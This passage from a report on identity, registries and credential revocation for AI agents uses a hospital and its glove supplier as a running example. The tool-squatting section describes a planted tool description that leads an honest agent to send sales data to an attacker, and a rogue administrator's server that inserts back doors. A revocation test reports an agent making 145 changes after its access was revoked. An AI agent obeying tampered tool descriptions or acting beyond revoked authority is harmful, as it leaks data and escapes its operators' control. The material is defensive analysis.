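| An open naming system | control of a domain name | the agent's operator pays for the domain and possibly a fee | mostly unsettled | the founding companies write rules that favour their own products |
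| A state body | company registration and whatever else the law requires | taxpayers, or operators through fees | the operator for false statements, while the law often shields the state | it refuses critics or foreign firms, or watches who deals with whom |
| A shared blockchain | almost nothing | whoever registers the agent, through a network fee | nobody, in practice | there is no gatekeeper to corrupt, but anyone can flood it with fakes |

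When the listed parties pay, the registry's operator earns more by approving more of them. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. A trade association of medical suppliers also has a conflict of interest, because the suppliers are its members. The hospitals could pay for the checks instead. If 50 hospitals each contributed £2,000 a year, the operator would have £100,000 a year to run the registry and a financial reason to satisfy the hospitals.

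Liability is harder, because the hospital usually has no contract with the operator. The supplier bought the listing, and the operator's terms probably limit what anyone else can claim. The EU's eIDAS regulation makes companies that issue certain electronic certificates liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently, and it presumes that issuers with the higher "qualified" status were at fault unless they prove otherwise. These rules would cover a registry of agents only if its service met the regulation's definition of a trust service, so the hospital should ask for a written promise of similar liability.

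A state can compel registration and punish false statements, which no trade association can do. Arbel and colleagues propose a national register of companies that own agents, which would rely on these powers. But state registers contain false entries too. Until March 2024, Britain's Companies House had little power to question what companies filed, and fraudsters registered companies in other people's names without their knowledge.

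There is some official demand for state-run IDs. Doug Cossa, the US intelligence official who said in August 2026 that the government had no unified identity system for agents, used a Defense Intelligence Agency conference to call for one. Cossa argued that agents have upended the older practice of giving users as little access as possible, because an agent gets everything it needs to work independently. PYMNTS compares the proposed ID to a digital birth certificate and reports that Cossa's office planned to start testing identity tools that autumn. This is good evidence that governments want IDs for the agents on their own networks, but much weaker evidence that they want a public registry, since Cossa was talking about identity across government agencies and not about private companies such as a hospital's glove supplier.

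### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open naming system that ties each agent to a web domain. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, adopted it on 10 November 2026. Eleven organisations support it, including GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Salesforce and DigiCert (Rudra, 2026, *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*).

The most detailed public account is a draft from April 2026 by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*. Suppose the supplier owns the domain medsupplies.example and wants to register version 1.4.0 of its ordering agent. The agent's name would be ans://v1.4.0.orders.medsupplies.example, and registration would go like this:

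1. The supplier generates the agent's keys and keeps the private ones. It sends a registration authority (the organisation that handles applications) the domain, the version number, at least one address where the agent answers, and a request for a certificate.
2. The registration authority sends back a random code. The supplier proves that it controls the domain by placing the code in the domain's public records, as in the MCP Registry, or on its website. Issuers of website certificates use the same procedure.
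3. The registration authority obtains two certificates. A server certificate covers the domain and stays the same from version to version. An identity certificate contains the full name, including the version.
4. The registration authority signs a record of the registration and adds it to a public transparency log. After this step nobody can alter the record without leaving evidence.
5. The supplier installs the certificates and publishes a few records in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. One of them points to the entry in the log.

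The two certificates come from different kinds of issuer. Any public issuer of website certificates can sign the server certificate, and browsers and servers already have those issuers' keys. Industry rules don't allow public issuers to put a name that starts with "ans://" in a certificate, so a private issuer has to sign the identity certificate. The hospital's software doesn't come with the private issuer's key, so somebody at the hospital has to install it, which amounts to a decision to trust that issuer.

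When the agent contacts the hospital, it presents its identity certificate through mutual TLS. The hospital checks the certificate against the private issuer's key and can then look up the registration in the log. Courtney and colleagues define three levels for checking an agent that answers a connection. Bronze is an ordinary certificate check. Silver adds a comparison of the certificate with the fingerprint in the domain's signed DNS records, and Gold adds a check of the log. The levels describe what the checking party did, so two visitors can reach different levels with the same agent, and an agent can't accurately advertise itself as Gold.

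Every change to the agent's software is supposed to get a new version number, a new identity certificate and a new entry in the log. The designers provide software that does this with one command. A complete version history would help the hospital match test results to the agent it is checking. But the supplier decides when to register a change, and the registration authority doesn't inspect the software, so an unreported model update would go unnoticed here too. Courtney and colleagues leave technical proof of what is running to future work.

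A domain can also change hands. If the supplier forgets to renew medsupplies.example, a stranger can buy it and might hope to inherit the agent's reputation. The registration authority therefore repeats the domain check at every renewal and new version, and has to revoke the old registration if it detects a new controller. A separate monitor compares the live DNS records with the log and publishes any mismatch. The monitor can't revoke registrations itself, and the registration authority must not act on one monitor's report alone. Otherwise, a malicious monitor could get honest agents' registrations revoked.

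Control of a domain is fairly weak evidence of an operator's legal identity, which a hospital would need to know in order to sue. The draft has a field for a Legal Entity Identifier, the code that GLEIF oversees, and allows a separate check of the organisation's identity. Both are optional for registration, but the hospital could require them.

The project is unfinished. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), the original proposal, described a universal directory for finding agents, whereas Courtney and colleagues leave searching to independent services that read the log. The Linux Foundation calls the specification, now seven documents long, "formalized", but the project's home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the published specifications as drafts under active development. The DNS records have changed too. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) treats ANS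 and DNS-AID, another scheme for finding agents through DNS, as separate approaches that each scatter an agent's details over several records. By November, according to Rudra, ANS used DNS-AID's format for its main records and added one of its own for the log.

Three of the five initial seats on the project's steering committee belong to people from GoDaddy, which sells domain names and runs GoDaddy's Agent Identity, a registry built on ANS. GoDaddy would benefit from a rule that gave every agent its own domain, though there is no sign of such a rule. The charter also has a reasonable safeguard. Rudra reports that the first election must take place within 12 months, and that after it no single company may hold half or more of the seats. Courtney and colleagues leave fees, name allocation and dispute resolution to a later paper on governance.

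### How a log proves that it contains an entry

The operator of a registry that uses an ordinary database can change an entry and deny that it was ever different. A transparency log makes such changes detectable by combining the fingerprints of all its entries into a single fingerprint.

Suppose a log has eight entries, A to H, and the supplier's agent is entry C. The log's software calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of each entry. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes: AB, CD, EF and GH. It repeats this to get ABCD and EFGH, and joins those two into a single root hash. The log's operator signs the root and publishes it. (Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree.)

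To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends the hospital only the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The hospital combines them with C to compute the root hash itself, then checks the result against the log's root hash.

| Step | The hospital already has | It adds from the proof | It calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the hash of entry C, from the entry itself | D | CD |
| 2 | CD | AB | ABCD |
| 3 | ABCD | EFGH | the root |

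If the result matches the signed root, the log contains entry C exactly as the hospital sees it. Changing the agent's booking limit in that entry from £5,000 to £500,000 would change C's hash, and therefore CD, ABCD and the root. A forger would need another entry with the same hash, and no published method can find one for SHA-256, the hash function ANS uses.

The proof stays small because each extra hash doubles the number of entries it can cover. Three hashes are enough for eight entries, and in general:

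hashes needed = log₂(number of entries), rounded up

Proving that an entry is in a log of 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, takes 30 hashes. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 960 bytes. The hospital can check it without downloading the log or trusting the server that sent the proof.

A second kind of proof shows that the log has only grown. If the hospital kept Monday's root, the operator can send a few hashes on Friday to show that the new root still includes all of Monday's entries in the same order. The operator couldn't produce those hashes if it had deleted any of those entries.

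A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, showing the hospital one that contains a fake agent in the supplier's name and showing the supplier one that doesn't. Every proof would be valid within its own log. The hospital and the supplier can catch this by comparing roots, but only if they think to. Courtney and colleagues propose publishing each root on a separate public ledger with an independent timestamp, so that everybody sees the same one. They consider this important because one company may run both the registration authority and the log, and could then forge an entry and seal it with no independent check. Another remedy in the draft is to have a different company run the log.

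The log preserves entries whether or not they are true. If a fraudster buys a lookalike domain and passes the domain check, the log will keep the entry for the fraudster's agent. If a supplier declares version 4 of a model but runs version 5, the log will show version 4. Incidents that nobody reports won't appear at all. But people who read the log may spot a false entry, and they can show afterwards who signed it.

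### DigiNotar and the weakest issuer

Website certificates show what can happen when an issuer fails. Web browsers accepted certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch company, for any site. In the summer of 2011 an attacker broke into its systems and, on 10 July, used them to create a valid certificate for Google's domains, even though Google had never been a DigiNotar customer. Someone with that certificate who could intercept a person's internet traffic could pose as Gmail and read the person's password, while the browser still showed a padlock.

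DigiNotar noticed the intrusion about nine days later. It cancelled the fake certificates it found, but missed the one for Google and didn't tell the public. At the end of August, a user in Iran posted a warning shown by the Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the issuers Google used. Investigators at the security firm Fox-IT counted 531 fake certificates. They found that users at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, had received the fake certificate for Google. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and the Dutch government took over its operations because many government websites relied on it. The company was bankrupt before the end of September.

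Google had done nothing wrong, and better security at Google or at a competing issuer wouldn't have helped. A browser that accepts 100 issuers is only as safe as the worst of them, and the same applies to the hospital. If it accepts ten issuers of agent credentials, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in every year, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With 50 issuers it is about 39.5%. The 1% figure is invented, but the risk grows with the length of the list.

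A registry can limit the damage by restricting what each issuer may vouch for. If the hospital accepts the trade association's signature only for medical suppliers, an attacker who steals the association's key can impersonate a glove company but not the hospital's bank. The hospital can also record in its contract which issuer signs for the supplier's agent and reject credentials from any other issuer, as Chrome's built-in list did for Google.

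The broader response was certificate transparency, which Google engineers designed and the IETF published in 2013. Issuers submit their certificates to public logs of the kind described above, and a log returns a signed promise to include each one. Since 2018 Chrome has refused newly issued public certificates without such promises. A thief who breaks into an issuer can still create a certificate for Google, but it is of little use unless it appears in a public log, and Google watches the logs. In 2015 the system revealed that a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had created certificates for Google's domains without permission. Google later removed Symantec's certificates from Chrome's list.

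Certificate transparency detects bad certificates but doesn't prevent them. It made detection more likely by letting the real owner of a name see everything issuers have signed in that name. An agent registry with a public log gives the supplier the same ability, and the supplier should set up an automatic alert for its own name. A small company that has never heard of the log won't benefit from it until something goes wrong.

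### ERC-8004, a registry without a gatekeeper

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and update by common rules, so no single company can rewrite it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed using one as a registry for agents that have never dealt with each other. The registry went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two related blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

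Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines three registries, each a program on the blockchain. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The reputation registry stores ratings, and the validation registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work. Anyone who pays the network fee can register an agent. No one confirms the operator's name, and the first version of the proposal left users to check that an agent's web domain belonged to it. In the newer version, each identity is a token that its owner can transfer. Ratings stay with the agent's number, so a fraudster could buy an identity with three years of good ratings and use it for a different agent.

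For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The validation registry was not yet in use on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
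| Ratings without a declared payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the entries are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents never got a link to a description file, and the richest 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of the agents. Some of this is harmless, since a platform may register names in bulk and give them to its customers later. But the total of 173,473 registrations is far higher than the number of working agents.

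The ratings are worse. De Rossi and colleagues originally wanted an agent to authorise each customer's feedback in advance. In the deployed version, any account can rate any agent except one that it owns or operates, and an owner can get around this by opening a new account. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person pretends to be many. Xiong and colleagues looked for it by tracing where each reviewer's account got its first money, and flagged those that shared a source. Shared funding isn't proof, because two honest reviewers could have received their first money from the same company. However, the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks much more like automated reviewing than real customer feedback.

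Faking a reputation is also cheap. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target t with one rating of

x = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. An attacker could bring that average down to zero with a single rating of about −155,000. If the registry allowed only scores from 0 to 100, an attacker would need more ratings to shift an average, but usually not many. An agent with four ratings that average 80 could reach 90 with four perfect scores, for about one cent on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed one perfect score to reach 90.

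The ERC-8004 specification warns about fake reviewers and doesn't present the raw average as a measure of trust. Each reader is meant to count only the reviewers it believes. Our hospital could exclude the fake ratings by counting only those from 12 other hospitals it knows. But it would first need a reliable list of which accounts belong to those hospitals, and that list would be another registry with an operator to trust.

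Some improvements don't require a gatekeeper. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a payment or task with each rating, limiting the influence of accounts with a common funder, and replacing the average with the median, which an attacker can fully control only by supplying about half the ratings. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a related limit that keeps extra fake accounts from increasing the trust that honest agents extend to the attacker's part of the network. These measures would make fraud harder, but a hospital still couldn't use them to learn a company's legal name.

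Use of the registry also varies widely between blockchains. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a separate measurement study, reports 10.32 ratings per registered identity on Base, 0.11 on Ethereum and 0.049 on BNB Smart Chain.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues more modestly that blockchain registries make specific claims auditable. If the supplier says that another hospital paid it on 3 October, a record on the blockchain can confirm the payment. That is useful, but an ordinary transparency log can also preserve such records, and it can be run by an operator that checks who is registering.

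### Lookalike names

A fraudster may find it easier to register a name like the supplier's than to steal its key. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) calls this threat tool squatting, after domain squatting, and defines it as deceptively registering or representing a tool, capability or resource to mislead agents or exploit how they find things. The attacker may register a fake tool, run a server that imitates a real one, or rewrite the description of a tool people already trust.

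Rewriting a description is the subtlest attack, because agents act on the descriptions they read. In one of the paper's examples, a disgruntled employee edits the description of a company tool that collects sales data. The description now says that the tool also sends a copy to a backup service, which the employee controls. An honest agent assumes the backup is a normal feature and may send the data there itself.

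Narajala and colleagues propose a registry controlled by an administrator as a defence. Before anyone can use an agent or tool, it must pass a security review, a check by two people or a check by software, and an administrator must register it. The registry holds the official description, so edits made elsewhere don't change it. Each tool also has a trust score based on its software version, known security flaws and maintenance. Agents get short-lived credentials only when they need them.

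The paper also shows how an administrator could defeat this. A rogue administrator registers a malicious server as "SecureCodeAnalyzerV2", gives it access to all the company's code, and changes the access rules to let every code-scanning agent use it. The server then inserts back doors into the code. The obvious remedy is to require a second person to approve every entry and rule change, which is little enough work for a hospital with a few dozen suppliers.

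This design works inside one organisation, where the administrator knows which tools the company meant to install. The operator of an open registry doesn't know this. If someone applies to list an agent at medsupplles.example, with an "l" in place of the "i", the applicant could be a fraudster or, just possibly, a family business called Medsupplles. The domain check doesn't distinguish between them, because either applicant would control the domain. Courtney and colleagues give a lookalike domain with a valid website certificate as a motivating example, but the minimum ANS registration would also accept such a domain.

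The supplier can't buy every lookalike name either. An 11-letter name such as "medsupplies" has 275 variants that differ by one substituted letter (11 × 25), and more that add a hyphen or a word such as "orders". The registry could compare each new name with existing ones, hold close matches for a person to review, and offer a quick way to settle disputes, as the domain name system has done since 1999. It would have to avoid giving large companies a veto over every small company with a similar name.

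The hospital can protect itself more simply by never choosing a supplier's agent through a name search. Instead, it should copy the exact identifier and key from the contract and have its software compare every character. Software easily catches an "l" where an "i" should be, which people often miss.

### Recognising another registry's entries

One registry is unlikely to list every agent. The trade association's registry might cover British suppliers, while a German syringe manufacturer is listed in a German one. The hospital could join both, but it would be easier if the trade association's registry accepted the German registry's entries.

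The registries would first have to agree on what an entry means. Suppose the British registry checks the domain, the company register and a director's approval, while the German one checks only the domain. If each treats the other's entries as equal to its own, a fraudster who couldn't pass the British checks will register in Germany instead. It is safer for each registry to recognise only the specific checks the other has made. The British registry can then accept the German domain check and mark the other fields "not checked".

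Recognition also shouldn't extend to a partner's partners by default. If the British registry recognises the German one, and the German one later recognises a third with no checks, the hospital could rely on an operator that nobody in Britain has looked at. Each registry should name the partners whose entries it accepts and keep the original issuer's signature on every imported fact.

There also has to be a way to tell that two entries describe the same company. In ANS, the identifiers for an agent's record and its provider are valid only within one registration authority, so Courtney and colleagues suggest using the Legal Entity Identifier to link registrations across authorities. Without a shared identifier, a supplier expelled from one registry could join another with a clean record.

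Limited recognition between registries already exists. AGNTCY's directory of agents can now verify an ANS identity. Singh and colleagues report that it can also import MCP and A2A records after software converts them to its format, and that its operators can restrict which other directories they exchange data with. These features make entries portable, but the original checks are no stricter.

Bilateral agreements between registries become unmanageable fairly quickly, since ten registries need 45 agreements and 50 need 1,225. With a common accreditor, each registry needs only one assessment. GLEIF already accredits the issuers of its company credentials. In the EU, national authorities supervise qualified issuers and publish lists that all member states recognise. For ANS, Courtney and colleagues would like a body similar to the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers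 agree on rules for website certificates.

The forum's rules matter because browser makers can enforce them. Only a few companies make the major browsers, and an issuer they remove loses its business almost at once, as DigiNotar did. Nobody has that power over agent registries yet. One hospital that stops accepting a registry would have little effect on it, so hospitals would have to act together, perhaps through a national health service that sets a single list for them. Companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic for many websites, could enforce rules on registries for online shops, but they run their own directories and would be judging their competitors.

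Accreditation can also keep out small developers who can't afford it, and it can turn into paperwork. DigiNotar had passed its audits. The accreditor could test a registry better by sending it fake applications without warning, such as one from a supplier that doesn't exist or one that imitates a real supplier. If the registry rejects all of 100 random fakes, the accreditor can be about 95% confident that it lets through no more than 3% of such applications. The test would take a few days' work, and the hospital would learn more from the results than from a certificate of accreditation.

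## Withdrawing a credential and ending access

Even if a registry checks a supplier thoroughly in December, its record can be wrong by January because a thief has copied the agent's key or the director who signed its mandate has resigned. MED-0417's credential runs until 31 March 2027. To end it sooner, someone needs the authority to cancel it, and every hospital that accepts it needs a way to find out that it has been cancelled.

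### Expiry, suspension and revocation

Expiry is the simplest way for a credential to end, because the hospital's software can read the date without contacting anyone. Suspension stops a credential temporarily, while revocation cancels it permanently before its expiry date.

Suspension is appropriate when misuse is only suspected. If MED-0417 starts booking deliveries at 3 a.m. and nobody at the supplier knows why, the registry can suspend it and lift the suspension later that morning if the activity proves legitimate. If a key is stolen, the registry should revoke the credential, because lifting a suspension would make the key work again for both the supplier and the thief. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for shared agent infrastructure, accordingly treats restoring a suspended credential and issuing a new one as separate operations. It also calls for a record of every status change, with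 the reason, the time, and the old and new status.

Someone also has to decide how much to withdraw:

| What to withdraw | When it fits | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| one running copy's key | one copy keeps booking the same delivery | nothing, if every copy has its own key |
| one delegation | the supplier no longer wants a contractor's agent to place orders | helpers with no other source of authority |
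| the agent's entry | every copy has the same fault | the agent's work at all 12 of its hospitals |
| the operator | the company is a fraud, or a thief controls its servers | every agent the company runs |

Withdrawing one delegation is the hardest to get right. Suppose that MED-0417 and the supplier's returns agent have each given the same helper permission to read stock levels. If the supplier cancels only MED-0417's grant, the helper should keep its access through the returns agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, express this as a rule:

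agents that lose access = agents with authority before the withdrawal − agents with authority after it

An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of valid grants connects it to a trusted starting point. Software that cancels everything below the withdrawn grant would wrongly cut off the helper. Software that follows the chain only inside one company could fail to cut off a haulier's agent further down. In 500 recorded runs of agent workflows, the unbroken-chain rule kept shared agents running in all 320 cases where cancelling everything would have stopped them.

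If the supplier cancels both of a helper's grants at once, the software has to remove both before it looks for surviving chains. If it checks each cancellation separately, it will find that the helper still has the other grant and leave it running. The rule assumes that one grant is enough, so it doesn't suit a helper that needs two approvals. If someone has stolen the helper's key, the supplier should revoke the helper itself, whatever grants it has.

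### Four ways for the hospital to find out

A revocation list is a signed file that the hospital downloads regularly. In the newer designs, each credential has a numbered position in a long row of bits, and the bit there shows whether the credential is still valid. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines such a list for the IETF, which was preparing it for publication as a standard in November. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele) defines the W3C's equivalent for verifiable credentials. A list of a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes before compression, less than a typical photo. With a second bit per credential, the list can also mark credentials as suspended.

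With a live query, the hospital asks the registry about MED-0417 and gets an answer about that agent alone. With short-lived credentials, the issuer doesn't have to announce a withdrawal because it can refuse to renew the credential. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes, which means 288 renewals a day for an agent that runs continuously. With a pushed alert, the registry notifies the hospital as soon as the status changes.

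| Method | Delay | If the server is down | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | until the saved copy expires | the saved copy works until it expires | the publisher can't tell which agent the hospital is checking |
| Live query | almost none | the hospital gets no answer | the registry's operator sees which hospital deals with which agent, and when |
| Short-lived credential | up to the credential's lifetime | agents lose access within minutes | the issuer sees which agents are active, but not where |
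| Pushed alert | seconds, if it arrives | the hospital hears nothing and may assume that all is well | the sender needs a list of everyone to alert |

One compromise is for the agent to fetch a recent signed answer from the registry and bring it along, which web engineers call stapling. This hides the hospital's dealings from the registry, but Looker and colleagues note that the answer is less up to date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that short lifetimes have another drawback: they work badly for long-running agents.

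Pushed alerts seem well suited to responding to a stolen key, though an alert can arrive without taking effect. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends the OpenID Foundation's protocol for such alerts, the Shared Signals Framework, for spreading revocations in near real time. The same paper calls revocation along chains of delegation "largely unsolved".

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested revocation on 16 rented servers. An identity server sent revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways (programs that decide whether to let a request through). The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and saved the revocation, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. Its four gateways let through all 112 requests sent to them, out of 225 in the whole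 test. The researchers chose that split, so the result shows how the failure happens but not how often. In another test, an AI agent that chose its own next steps after the revocation made 145 changes to files and databases when part of the path was blocked. When the path was intact, the gateways refused every later request.

The registry shouldn't count a revocation as complete just because the hospital's server replies "received". The hospital can check that access has ended by sending the stock system a harmless request with a revoked test credential and confirming that the system refuses it. The hospital should also download the revocation list about every hour, in case an alert goes missing.

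### When the registry doesn't answer

If the hospital admits agents whenever it can't reach the registry, a thief can keep using a revoked key by blocking the hospital's connection. If it refuses all agents instead, anyone who takes the registry offline can stop automatic deliveries to every hospital that uses the registry.

The rule for stored keys also suits saved status answers. The system uses the last answer until it expires, then refuses requests. The software in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), which controls what agents may do to cloud systems, works this way. In 1,000 test cases where it couldn't reach the revocation service, it refused every request once its saved answers had expired. When the connection worked and the software checked for updates every five seconds, it took at most 5.2 seconds to enforce a revocation.

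The hospital can set different age limits for different actions. It might accept a day-old answer from the registry when an agent checks glove stocks, because a thief would gain little from that information, but require a new answer for each booking.

### The longest time a thief can keep access

Suppose a thief copies MED-0417's private key. The supplier has to notice, and the registry has to publish the revocation. But the hospital may have saved an "active" answer just before that, and just before the saved answer expires, the thief can use it to get one more access token. In the worst case:

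longest access = time to detect + time to publish + life of the saved answer + life of the last token

With a one-hour cache and a 15-minute token, a bad morning might go like this:

| Time | Event | Minutes added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.00 a.m. | the thief first uses the key | |
| 10.00 a.m. | the supplier notices and tells the registry | 240 |
| 10.10 a.m. | the registry publishes the revocation, moments after the hospital saved an "active" answer | 10 |
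| 11.10 a.m. | the saved answer expires, moments after the thief used it to get a last token | 60 |
| 11.25 a.m. | the token expires | 15 |

The thief has access for five hours and 25 minutes, and the hospital's settings account for 75 minutes of that. A fresh status check before issuing each new token would remove 60 of those minutes, and checking again each time the agent uses a token would remove most of the other 15.

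The formula can understate the delay if the hospital's systems are badly set up. If a proxy keeps the list for an hour and the stock system then keeps its copy for another hour, that copy can be two hours old. The hospital should therefore count the age of an answer from when the registry signed it. Refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens without logging in again, can also extend access for weeks if nobody checks the agent's status at each renewal. The IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft, requires servers to revoke all refresh tokens on request. It only recommends revoking access tokens already in use, because doing so may not be technically feasible, so the last 15 minutes may be unavoidable.

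Ending an agent's access may not stop jobs it has already started. A delivery that the thief books at 11.24 may arrive on Thursday, long after the token has expired. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that cancelling a task is only a request, and that a queue may already have accepted the work. In the paper's tests, a scheduled job still ran when the controller only cancelled the task or only stopped new grants of authority. It failed when the system due to carry it out also blocked it. The hospital needs such a block on its order queue, and somebody has to go through MED-0417's pending bookings to separate the thief's from the supplier's.

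An agent's speed also increases the damage possible in each minute before access ends. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) multiplies an agent's speed by the lifetime of its credential. At 100 operations a second, a 60-second credential allows 6,000 operations after revocation. Over the hospital's 75 minutes, a thief booking one £2,000 delivery of gloves every second could order £9 million worth, if nothing else stopped them.

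Parakhin's remedy is to limit the number of operations a credential allows, as well as how long it lasts. In a simulation, a credential good for 50 operations allowed 50 after revocation, however fast the agent was. This result follows from the definition, but the idea is useful. It works only if the hospital makes a fresh status check when the 50 run out, because software relying on a saved "active" answer would issue the thief another 50.

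### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, a thief stole tokens that gave Salesloft's Drift access to other companies' data. Drift is a chat program that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Google's threat researchers published the main account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published its own timeline.

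| Date in 2025 | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August | first known misuse of the tokens | Google |
| 12 August | the thief first enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account | Cloudflare |
| 17 August | the thief copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes | Cloudflare |
| 18 August | the misuse continues until at least this date | Google |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Google and Cloudflare |
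| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare | Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google finds that the thief also had tokens for Drift's email connection, and revokes them | Google |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own affected customers | Cloudflare |

Cloudflare says hundreds of organisations were affected. Google's report gives no total, but the company's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 that might be affected.

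Twelve days passed between the first known misuse and the revocation, about 230 times the 75 minutes in the hospital example. Almost all of that was detection time, since Salesloft revoked the connections on the day it detected the problem, according to its *Trust Center*. If Salesloft had detected the theft on 8 August, even a 75-minute delay would have ended access days before the thief first entered Cloudflare's account. But the thief finished copying Cloudflare's cases three days before the revocation, so a faster revocation system would not have helped Cloudflare.

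Cloudflare and Workday, both Drift customers, learned of the problem on 23 August, three days after Drift's tokens were revoked. Cloudflare didn't know about the theft on 20 August, even though Salesloft had published a notice on its website. The delay mattered because the thief was searching the stolen data for more passwords and keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them, but revoking Drift's tokens didn't cancel them, and Cloudflare couldn't replace them until it knew about the theft. A revocation alert should therefore include the reason and the earliest suspected date of misuse, so that the hospital knows which logs and orders to check.

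The first revocation was also incomplete. The thief had used the email tokens on 9 August, 19 days before Google cancelled them. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, and Salesloft had to ask those customers to cancel the keys themselves.

Kolhe (2026), who works for Okta, a seller of identity software, argues in *AI Security* that the case shows that companies need a shared signal that cancels access across all of them. Such a signal could have saved most of the three days, but nobody could have sent it before someone detected the theft.

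The Drift breach is only a partial guide to AI agents. Salesloft markets Drift as an AI chat agent, but the AI's behavior didn't cause the breach. A thief stole the tokens and used them with ordinary scripts. The case is a good model for the theft of access tokens from a software company that runs agents for many suppliers, because one theft would open many customers' systems at once. Tying the tokens to a private key would help, unless the thief also got the key.

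The Drift case is less comparable to an agent that misbehaves with its own valid credential. Some of the warning signs at Drift were logins from unfamiliar internet addresses, but a faulty agent would connect from its usual ones. The hospital would have to notice that the orders themselves were odd. It might do so quickly if three lorryloads of gloves arrived, but much more slowly if the agent was copying data.

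Since detection may take days, the hospital also needs limits that apply before anyone notices a problem. If it allowed MED-0417 to book at most £5,000 a day, 12 days of undetected misuse would cost up to £60,000. A limit on how many records an agent can read would have slowed the copying at Cloudflare, which took three minutes. A 75-minute delay would have been far too long to stop it.

### Who may revoke, and how to appeal

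The supplier should be able to revoke its own agent at any time without giving a reason. It needs a way to do this even if its key is stolen, such as a separate recovery key or a call to the registry from a number already on file. The trade association should be able to revoke the credential it signed if a fact in it turns out to be false. In *VERA*, only the organisation that made a grant can sign its withdrawal, and the software rejects attempts by anyone else.

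The hospital can shut the agent out of its own stock system immediately, and should report why. But its report alone shouldn't end the agent's access at the other 11 hospitals. The hospital might be mistaken or in a billing dispute, and a competitor could invent a complaint. The registry could suspend the agent quickly on fairly weak evidence of a theft, for 48 hours at most, and require much stronger evidence and a second person's approval to revoke its credential. Withdrawing a whole operator should require the strongest evidence, because it stops the most services.

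Salesforce's response to the Drift theft shows how a broad cut-off can disrupt customers' work. On 28 August, Salesforce disabled Drift's connection and, later that day, every Salesloft product "until further notice", according to Martin in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*. Salesloft objected that there was no evidence of malicious activity in its other products. Users of those products had to work with old customer records, and their sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Salesforce restored the connections, except Drift's, ten days later on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek.

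Salesforce's caution was defensible. Investigators found that the thief had looked around Salesloft's main application between March and June, but they found no evidence of anything worse there. On 28 August nobody could have been sure that the thief had done nothing worse. The suspension was probably right for the first day or two, but ten days is a long time for a business to go without a service because of a suspicion.

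A registry could do the same damage by accident. If a software company runs agents for 100 suppliers and each supplies 12 hospitals, mistakenly revoking the company's credential would break 1,200 connections. A clerk who picks the wrong row, or a program that shifts every position in a revocation list by one, could cause this in seconds. The hospital's software should alert a person when many agents lose their status at once, but it shouldn't ignore the change, because a mass revocation might be the correct response to a break-in at an issuer.

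The registry should send the operator the reason for the withdrawal and the evidence so that it can appeal, leaving out anything that would help a thief. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the case. The deadline for the review should depend on what the agent does. Ten days is too slow if the hospital keeps only five days of gloves. During the review, the agent could propose deliveries for staff to approve if the supplier's key is safe.

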